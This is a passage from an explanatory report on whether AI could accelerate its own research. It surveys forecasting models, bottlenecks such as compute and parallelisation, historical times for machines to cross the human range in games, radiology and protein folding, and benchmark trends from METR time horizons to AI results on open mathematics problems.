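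In the last stage, the forecasters ask whether improvements in taste could keep progress accelerating with no extra coding or computing power. Suppose each doubling of *S* comes with *m* doublings of taste. Effort then grows in proportion to *S*<sup>*m*</sup>, and the growth rate of *S* is proportional to

*S*<sup>*m*−β</sup>

If *m* is greater than β, each doubling of *S* is faster than the last. If β is 1, for example, the next doubling of *S* needs twice as much effort per unit of growth as the last. If *m* is 0.5, taste has improved by a factor of only 1.4, so the next doubling takes 41% longer. If *m* is 1.2, taste has improved by a factor of 2.3, so it takes 13% less time. The forecasters call this continued acceleration a taste-only singularity.

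If research taste were the only thing improving, one author's parameter values imply that each doubling of the research speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. In 38% of simulations, however, each doubling is faster than the last. The full model also includes growing computing power and better coding, so it can still produce a fast rise when taste alone would not.

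In the corresponding calculation in the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last. The forecasters attribute most of the difference to a new estimate of how quickly AI improves at taste. They based it on how fast AI has moved through the human range, from beginner to best expert, on various measures. The estimate assumes that taste improves like the skills researchers have already measured. If feedback is what limits AI, as Wei and Karpathy argue, taste could improve much more slowly.

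The forecasters acknowledge that only some of the model's values are based on data and the rest are guesses. Its results are most useful for showing how much depends on research taste. Until AI has good taste, the lack of it limits what abundant coding can achieve. After that, further improvements in taste are the main way an intelligence explosion could occur in the model.

Progress depends less on that skill in a simpler model from METR. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions and assumes that computing power and software efficiency will keep growing at their present pace. In most of its simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times higher. Its author concludes that existing trends could produce extremely powerful AI even without superhuman taste. Under a strict Amdahl's law, automating 99% of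 the work would speed research up at most a hundredfold, so the simulated gains require more complete automation, looser bottlenecks or a continued rise in computing power.

### Computing power, waiting and crowds of AI researchers

Even an AI with perfect research taste would still need to run experiments. Forethought considers two objections based on this: a company with a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training a new generation of models can take months.

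Forethought argues that better software eases both limits. More efficient algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. If each experiment needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A more efficient training run can also finish sooner. Forethought still expects these limits to slow AI progress, but not necessarily to stop it from accelerating.

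This answer depends on experiments that use little computing power remaining useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much algorithmic progress has mainly helped large training runs. If that continues, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might invent better algorithms that help only when someone buys more chips. The answer also depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a study that tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power was inconclusive.

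Researchers can also slow one another down. Many models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already millions of them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they will not double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

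Trammell identifies two causes of this limit in AI research. Later parts of a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but do not shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they produce. AI copies can share code and experiment logs without years of education, so switching from people to AI could greatly raise the number of researchers who can work usefully at once. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

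He therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelisation technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide and combine their work. Useful effort depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or researchers. If the technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly but still faster than the technological frontier, an explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

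Trammell and Forethought agree that AI could greatly increase the number of researchers, but they disagree about how many could work usefully at the same time. Nobody has measured this well. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work, and the experimenters could see how far better coordination tools raise that size. Such limits would matter less if each agent became much better at research, so improvements in research taste could still help after adding agents no longer did.

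### Whether today's loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine these forces into a single condition that researchers could check against data. They ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no further growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. The feedback loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort;
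- the growth in research effort for a given gain in AI capability;
- the gain in AI capability for a given growth in algorithmic efficiency.

They estimate the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. From past data, they estimate the third quantity at about 6.5, meaning that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points. The condition is then 1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1, where *x* is the increase in research effort per ECI point, so *x* must exceed about 0.15, or 15% more effort per point.

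Almost no direct evidence exists on *x*, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that its models made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The real figure is probably lower, since Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. Total research effort also grows by less than staff productivity, because part of that effort is computing power.

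But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold improvement a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold for all the software that goes into a model. Using tenfold and leaving the rest unchanged would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the reported 9%. The threshold would be higher if total research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, because each unit of effort would then yield less. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

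Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain an acceleration now but seems to be getting stronger. Two of them call the calculation a very loose first draft in a note about the paper (METR, 2026), and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even a loop too weak to sustain an acceleration can add to progress, and the pace can hold or rise while companies keep adding researchers and chips.

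The paper also describes how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose the cost of training a model consists of two equal parts, and AI can improve the algorithms for only one of them. The other part still costs as much as before, so overall efficiency can at most double. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computing costs instead of a researcher's time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are inexpensive to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with choosing a model's basic design. Progress could come in spurts, each lasting until some part that AI cannot improve takes up most of the cost.

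### Low-hanging fruit

The economist Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe a similar limit in what they call an apple-picking model of AI research. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* quotes their comparison of an AI agent with a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can pick every apple up to a certain height, including some that people missed, but can't reach the rest. A person and a robot may pick the same number of apples but leave the tree in very different states, because the robot has taken only the low ones.

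According to Cunningham and Shetty, agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human work. Running an agent a second time did not add another week's worth, because the first run had already found most of what the agent could find. A person who spent a second week on the problem, however, could build on the first week's work.

If a research agent makes a program 5% faster in a day, it doesn't follow that a hundred agents could do a hundred times as much. But a newer model may find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, and agents have improved since March 2026. Whether agents keep finding improvements depends on how fast their abilities grow compared with how fast the remaining improvements get harder to find. The AI Futures model includes a similar comparison, between *m* and β.

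Iyer goes further and takes the apple-picking model to imply that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. In Iyer's view, taste is the weakest link in research, and AI speeds up junior assistants more than senior researchers. The apple-picking model alone doesn't establish that AI lacks taste. An agent might instead fail to reach the higher apples because it loses track of long projects or cannot learn from its earlier attempts.

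### Help from agents that are bad at research

Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that people should not judge how much AI speeds up research by how well it does research alone. A company could pair people who have good taste with AI that lacks it, and use the AI to shorten the time between having an idea and learning whether it works.

He lists tasks that would help, such as turning instructions into code, working out what a researcher meant, running experiments and fixing small failures, checking for bugs, and noticing odd results. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and companies can train AI to do them without new discoveries in machine learning. Many have a clear measure of success. For the others, companies can record what their own researchers type and train models to imitate it.

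By Amdahl's law, the speedup from AI depends on how much of a researcher's time goes to tasks the AI can do. If those tasks take 70% of the week, an AI that did them instantly would make the researcher 3.3 times as fast, even if it never had a good research idea. If they take 90%, the limit is 10 times. An agent's score on whole research projects does not measure this share, because an agent that cannot complete any project on its own might still do most of the work in each.

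Iyer and Paleka both think taste is hard to automate. Iyer emphasises that progress then depends on the few people who have it, while Paleka emphasises that those people could get much more done if they had faster help. Which effect matters more depends on how these people currently split their time between choosing ideas and trying them out.

Paleka's argument applies more to the work people do between experiments than to the experiments themselves. If a training run takes three weeks, an agent that writes the code in a minute can start the run sooner, and an agent that monitors the run can catch a fault on the first night, but the researcher still has to wait three weeks for the result.

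## Past cases of machines taking over skilled work

The AI Futures forecasters' estimate for research taste depends on how fast AI moves through the human range, from beginner to best expert. An AI system that does research as well as a weak graduate student should soon do it better than anyone alive if that range is narrow, but could take decades to get there if it is wide.

### The argument that the human range is narrow

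In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the best-known case that human intelligence spans a narrow range. He drew intelligence as a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end. People usually picture a much shorter line, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky wrote that the distance between those two is "tiny, in the space of brain designs", because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and at most minor genetic differences separate them.

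*What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes a 2015 talk in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom forecast AI's progress. He expected AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. He then expected it to pass Ed Witten, a leading physicist, "a few moments later", and said progress would not stop at human level.

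Bostrom's sentence about time follows from Yudkowsky's sentence about the design of brains only if a small difference in design takes little work to find. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the pace of AI, gives a reason to doubt this. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Similarly, harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if improving on the best brains were extremely hard. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person has nearly the same brain structure as a healthy one, yet nobody thinks that an AI system at the brain-dead person's level would be close to the healthy person's.

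People with similar brains perform very differently. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. But some of these gaps may come from training or effort, and they don't show how long AI takes to cross the range of human performance. AI Impacts therefore also looked up when machines had entered and left that range on particular tasks.

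### Crossing times

The table gives the dates for five tasks that AI Impacts investigated, and for a form of poker.

| Task | Machine enters the range | Machine reaches the top | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best human rating | 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956, beginner | 1994, level with the world champion | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, above the top-ranked player | more than 30 |
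| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | about 20 |
| Limit hold 'em poker | 1997, better than average | 2015, unbeatable | 18 |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

Chess has the best measurements, because players have Elo ratings that rise when they win and fall when they lose. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much against them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes a rating of 800 as beginner level. It dates machChess play at that level to 1957, based on a graph by Moravec, who does not appear to have given a source. For the top of the human range, AI Impacts chose the year in which a program called Rybka reached 2902, when the human record was Garry Kasparov's 2851. It did not use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because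 winning one match does not establish that a player is stronger overall.

The evidence for Go's starting date is weaker, because early programs did not enter human tournaments and so had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies instead on informed guesses from a programmer and a Go wiki. The final date is better supported. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and by October a new version was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100.

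AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. Part of the evidence for the program's strength is that IBM's share price reportedly rose after shareholders saw it play. By 1962 it could beat a decent local player. The crossing ends with a 1994 match between the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley, who had pancreatic cancer, withdrew. AI Impacts' label of "superhuman" is generous, because Chinook never beat him.

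The same label is too strong for StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They thought it had been possible for a program to beat a newcomer ever since the game came out. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. That puts AlphaStar at a high professional level, or perhaps lower if it is not allowed to give commands faster than a person can. AlphaStar also played StarCraft II, a later game than the one used for the start date.

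The poker dates come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that followed AI Impacts' template. Programmers tested their poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs, so nobody knows when one first matched a beginner. The 18 years therefore cover only the upper part of the range of human skill.

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and the task is to name what each one contains in up to five guesses. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that five people tried the task without training, with a median error rate of 19%. For trained performance, it uses the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had learned many of the categories. An AI system called AlexNet reached 15.3% in 2012, and another system reached 4.5% in 2015. Hardly anyone practises this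 task, so the best possible human error rate could be well below 5.1%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as average human performance and defines superhuman performance as half that error rate, which AI reached in 2017. By its definitions, AI went from beginner to superhuman in four years.

### What the dates measure

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) took the early versions of these figures as strong evidence against Yudkowsky's picture, since computers had needed decades to get from mediocre to brilliant "in field after field". Self-driving cars seemed to be another example. In 2017 they appeared to have stalled at a level above the worst drivers and below the best, although driving relies on seeing and moving, which evolution has refined in everyone. (Companies have since put driverless taxis on the streets of several cities,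 so the stall did not last.)

But most of the gap between a chess beginner and a champion comes from practice. The beginner may have played for a month and the champion for twenty years, though their brains differed little when they started. Yudkowsky's argument concerns what different brains could do with the same training, and that range is probably much narrower. For example, AI went from the lower end of champion level on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating the best player in two or three years, though AI Impacts guesses that crossing the full range would have taken at least a decade. The wider range, which includes differences in training, is still the relevant one for high-skill tasks, because years of training separate the people who can do the work from those who cannot.

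Chess and image recognition also differ in how long machines took to reach the human range compared with how long they took to cross it. If Moravec's figure is right, the first complete chess program could already play like a beginner, so nearly the whole history of computer chess until 2006 lies within the human range. In image recognition, researchers worked for more than 14 years before a system matched an untrained person, then needed only three more to match a trained one. This fits Moravec's paradox, because ordinary human vision is already very good. Someone who had seen only one of these cases would have wrongly predicted how quickly machines would cross the human range in the other.

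Chess machines improved about as fast at levels no person could reach as they had on the way up from beginner. The best machine's rating rose from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, an average gain of about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, according to AI Impacts, a gain of about 47 points a year after 2006. The first average depends on an unsourced figure, and equal rating gains may not be equally hard to make. But if difficulty for people had greatly slowed the progress of chess programs, we would expect the second average to be much lower.

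But chess programs also gained faster hardware and better algorithms over this period. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows the top programs on the Swedish rating list. The leader in 1984, when the list begins, ran on a 4 MHz processor, and the program that passed human level in 2005 (a year before AI Impacts' date) ran at 1,200 MHz. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* uses games between old and new versions of one program to estimate that computing power explains 30–50% of recent rating gains and better algorithms explain the rest. That test used fast games, and the result may not hold for longer ones.

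Hardware changed even more abruptly in Go. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* records an event in November 2014 that used laptops with two processor cores, and a match eleven months later in which AlphaGo used 1,202 processors. AlphaGo also had the support of a large AI company's staff. Some of the jump in playing strength therefore came from increased spending, and progress in earlier decades may have been slow partly because few people were working on the problem. A crossing time depends on both the task and how much effort people put into it.

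Each of these programs also did only one task. Chinook could not play chess, and improving a chess program did not improve image recognition. Developers had to start almost from scratch on each new task, and they mostly chose tasks with fixed rules and clear scores. AI Impacts notes that most of its examples are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently.

### Radiology

Even the strongest chess programs have not put chess players out of work. Vazquez Nunez, who writes about the effect of AI on Go, points out that people value these games for more than the quality of the moves. A patient, however, wants a correct diagnosis and may not care who makes it. Radiology, in which doctors interpret X-rays and other scans, is therefore a fairer test of whether a machine that matches experts will replace them.

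In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was completely obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

AI systems soon matched radiologists on particular tests. In 2017 Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues presented *CheXNet*, a neural network trained on over 100,000 chest X-rays. On 420 test images, it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. But neither the network nor the radiologists had the patients' histories, which radiologists normally consult. In 2023 Lång and colleagues reported a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in about 80,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, radiologists read the scans with the help of AI, which selected scans for a second reader. The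 radiologists using AI detected at least as many cancers with 44% fewer readings.

Demand for radiologists nevertheless grew. Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Vacancy rates were also at a record high, and average pay was $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than at the time of Hinton's prediction. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

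Radiologists in a study of Vancouver hospitals spent about 36% of their time reading images. Radiologists also supervise scans, carry out procedures, teach, and discuss cases with other doctors. By Amdahl's law, a system that read every image instantly would make the radiologists in the study at most 1.6 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.64). If the number of scans rose by 56%, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before. Cheaper and faster readings can encourage doctors to order more scans, and an ageing population needs more of them.

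The systems also covered less of the work of reading scans than their test scores suggested. A typical product looks for one or a few conditions in one kind of scan, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there. Accuracy also often falls when a system is used at a new hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found in 2018 that a network for detecting pneumonia could identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital helped predict pneumonia in the training data but not elsewhere.

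Some of the delay in radiology had nothing to do with AI's ability. Regulators have to approve medical software, insurers decide whether to pay for it, and hospitals worry about who is liable for a missed tumour. These obstacles slow only adoption, so the delay isn't evidence that AI progress slowed, but the case does illustrate why anyone who hears that AI has matched experts should ask which part of their work was tested. A company automating its own AI research would face fewer such obstacles, since it needs no regulator's approval to let an agent run an experiment, but its researchers, like radiologists, do many things that no single test covers.

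### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply, but working out its shape in a laboratory can take months or years. From the early 1970s they hoped to calculate the shape from the sequence, but for decades the results were too inaccurate for most uses.

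Since 1994, researchers have competed every two years in CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018, and a redesigned version won the next round, in 2020, by a wide margin. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2020 version had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. For many proteins, the predictions were about as accurate as a laboratory measurement. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

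Predicting protein structures was unusually well suited to machine learning. The input was always a sequence and the output a set of coordinates, and a formula could score any answer against the measured shape. Laboratories had built a public archive of measured structures over decades, and it held about 170,000 by 2020. Biologists had also collected the sequences of huge numbers of related proteins from different species. These sequences help predict a protein's shape because, if two parts of the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a compensating mutation in the other. Nobody in the prediction contest had seen the answers, so a team could not win by fitting its method to the test.

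Wei's account of verifiable tasks would predict this. Protein structure prediction was also hard for people in a different way from chess. No scientist could look at a long sequence and see the protein's shape, so AlphaFold had no range of human ability to pass through, and it learned from experimental results rather than by copying how experts reason. The fifty years of slow progress were therefore a poor guide to how soon the problem would be solved once enough data, computing power and better network designs were available together.

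People had already done much of the research, however. They had recognised the problem as important, built the archive, agreed on a score and organised the contest. AlphaFold's human developers then spent years trying out designs for the network. AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can solve a hard scientific problem that people have set up in this way, but not that AI can find such problems or set them up itself. The rest of biology also did not speed up as much. A drug company that knows a protein's shape still has to find a molecule that affects the protein and test whether the molecule is safe in people.

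### From specialised systems to general-purpose models

Unlike all of these systems, each of today's leading models can write code, answer medical questions and prove theorems. This breadth could help models pass through expert level much faster. A single improvement in training can raise performance on thousands of tasks, so a company can justify spending far more on it than anyone spent on draughts. Models have recently passed through expert-level mathematics so quickly that decades no longer seem a sensible default estimate of how long this takes.

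Part of the difference may come from faster growth in computing power. The processors behind the leading programs on the Swedish chess list became 300 times faster (in clock speed) in the 21 years from 1984 to 2005. If computing power triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for AI experiments, it grows 300-fold in just over five years. Clock speed is a crude measure, and chess programs also needed better algorithms, but progress that took decades in the last century might take several years now even if the task were equally hard.

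Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. He put that time at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, which is much longer than Bostrom's "few moments" but much shorter than AI needed for chess or Go. Whether this makes the range narrow depends on the purpose, since five years would be short for a university deciding whom to train but long for a forecaster who expected AI to cross the range in weeks.

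It is also less clear what crossing the human range would mean for a general-purpose model. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the habit of ranking AI systems on a single scale of intelligence, with people as the benchmark. A general-purpose model can be better than any doctor at recalling rare diseases and worse than a careful student at noticing that it has misread a chart. It would then be above the human range on one task and within it on the other, so no single date would mark its crossing.

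In research, an AI system might take two years to cross the range of human skill at proving stated theorems, but fifteen to cross it at deciding which theorems are worth proving. Records from games are little help in making the second estimate, because chess programs never had to choose which game to play.

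## Benchmark trends, from timed tasks to open mathematics problems

If difficulty for people slows AI progress, graphs of AI performance should flatten as the tasks reach expert level. The two best-known trend lines for general-purpose models, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), have not flattened. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a benchmark cannot show a slowdown on tasks harder than any it contains. Mathematics provides a stricter test because some of its problems went unsolved for decades despite experts' attempts, and a computer can check a complete formal proof.

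### How METR estimates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers Kwa, West and colleagues start by timing people on tasks of very different lengths. One task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Another, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years of relevant experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers had to estimate.

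Each AI agent then attempts each task about eight times. The researchers count every attempt as a success or a failure, with human performance as the pass mark where a task has a sliding score. They then fit this curve for each agent:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the agent's time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, which σ turns into a 50% chance of success.

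The same curve gives the horizon for other success rates. For the models in the paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetric, 20% of five-hour tasks.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The table shows later models.

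| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. In March, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

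Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later in 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months, and so did the UK AI Security Institute, using the 80% horizon. The horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year if it doubles every 207 days, eightfold if it doubles every four months and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. All the recent estimates are faster than the long-run average, so growth has sped up rather than flattened.

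When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs many tasks that the model fails about as often as it completes. It has few tasks that long, so one or two lucky successes can move the estimate by hours. METR also said its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. If progress slowed on software tasks that take a person several weeks, METR would not be able to detect it with its current tasks.

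### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the ECI from many benchmarks, so it covers more kinds of task. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, it later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose about 16 points a year.

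The index now includes newer models. According to the newsletter thezvi, Epoch AI found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied, whereas Anthropic had previously trailed. This result doesn't show whether the best score is rising faster or slower than before.

Up to September 2026, the index shows no slowdown relative to the recent trend. It also shows no clear acceleration, despite OpenAI's growing use of AI for its own coding. Someone who expected automated coding to double the pace of progress by now could reasonably say that something has held it back, but the cause is not necessarily a hard step in research. The new coding agents may have had too little time to affect finished models.

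### Whether working time measures difficulty

METR's horizon is only indirect evidence about high-skill work, because longer tasks are more difficult on average but not reliably so. Across the models Kwa and colleagues tested, task length accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates, but tasks of the same length differ widely in how hard they are for AI. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon, since an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

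The method also leaves out some information about skill. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and the failures do not count towards a task's length. Suppose one programmer in ten sees a trick and finishes in an hour, while the other nine never finish. METR would record a one-hour task, the same as for an hour of routine work that anyone in the trade could do. (Some people may also have failed for duller reasons, such as running out of patience.)

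The time horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues tested AI agents on real repairs to METR's own software. These repairs took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as they took the software's maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A horizon of five hours in contractor time could therefore be between 17 minutes and an hour in maintainer time. Research groups consist mostly of people who have worked on the same problems for years, so a horizon based on newcomers' times will overstate how much of their work an agent could take over.

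*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* proposes describing a task by several features instead of by its length alone. One analyst looked for features that would explain why AI performance is uneven across METR's tasks. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 features, including whether an agent could check its own score with little effort, whether the task resembled common training tasks and whether it required a new idea. The analyst then compared these ratings with how much better or worse four recent models did than their fitted curves predicted.

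The only feature with a significant effect was whether an agent could solve the task by combining known approaches, and that effect was barely significant on one of three measures. This doesn't support the theory that AI does best where work is easy to check, but METR's tasks are a poor test of it. They are all software tasks that a computer can grade, so they vary little in how easy they are to check.

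METR's method cannot measure the hardest intellectual work, such as problems nobody has solved, because there is no successful attempt to time.

### From competition problems to FrontierMath

In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, were too difficult for AI to solve in real time. Prediction markets gave AI less than a 20% chance of a gold medal that year. Within weeks, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*. OpenAI said the model was a general reasoning model with no special training for the contest.

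FrontierMath, a harder benchmark from Epoch AI, has a top level called Tier 4, which contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

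The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Early scores may have been a little too low, because a wrong reference answer makes a correct solution count as a failure, but this could not explain most of the rise. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and The Decoder notes that this funding became public only after an OpenAI model had set a record on the test.

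The rise in Tier 4 scores from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that expert-level difficulty slows AI down. But mathematicians had already solved every Tier 4 problem. In a FrontierMath run with a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### Open problems

The first of 2026's famous results came in May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points. Mathematicians had believed for decades that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found better ones. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

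In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a result on the Jacobian conjecture obtained with Claude. Others had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). In August an internal version of OpenAI's Astra produced results on ten more problems. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of its existing model Sol (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

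The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI turned to open problems because its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of them. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

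Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, told Sky News that within a year AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician, and then to that of a top researcher (interview reported in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*). This is one expert's impression, and it covers only the upper part of the human range. Even so, the change seems fast compared with chess, where programs took 49 years to go from beginner to champion.

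### What mathematicians have verified

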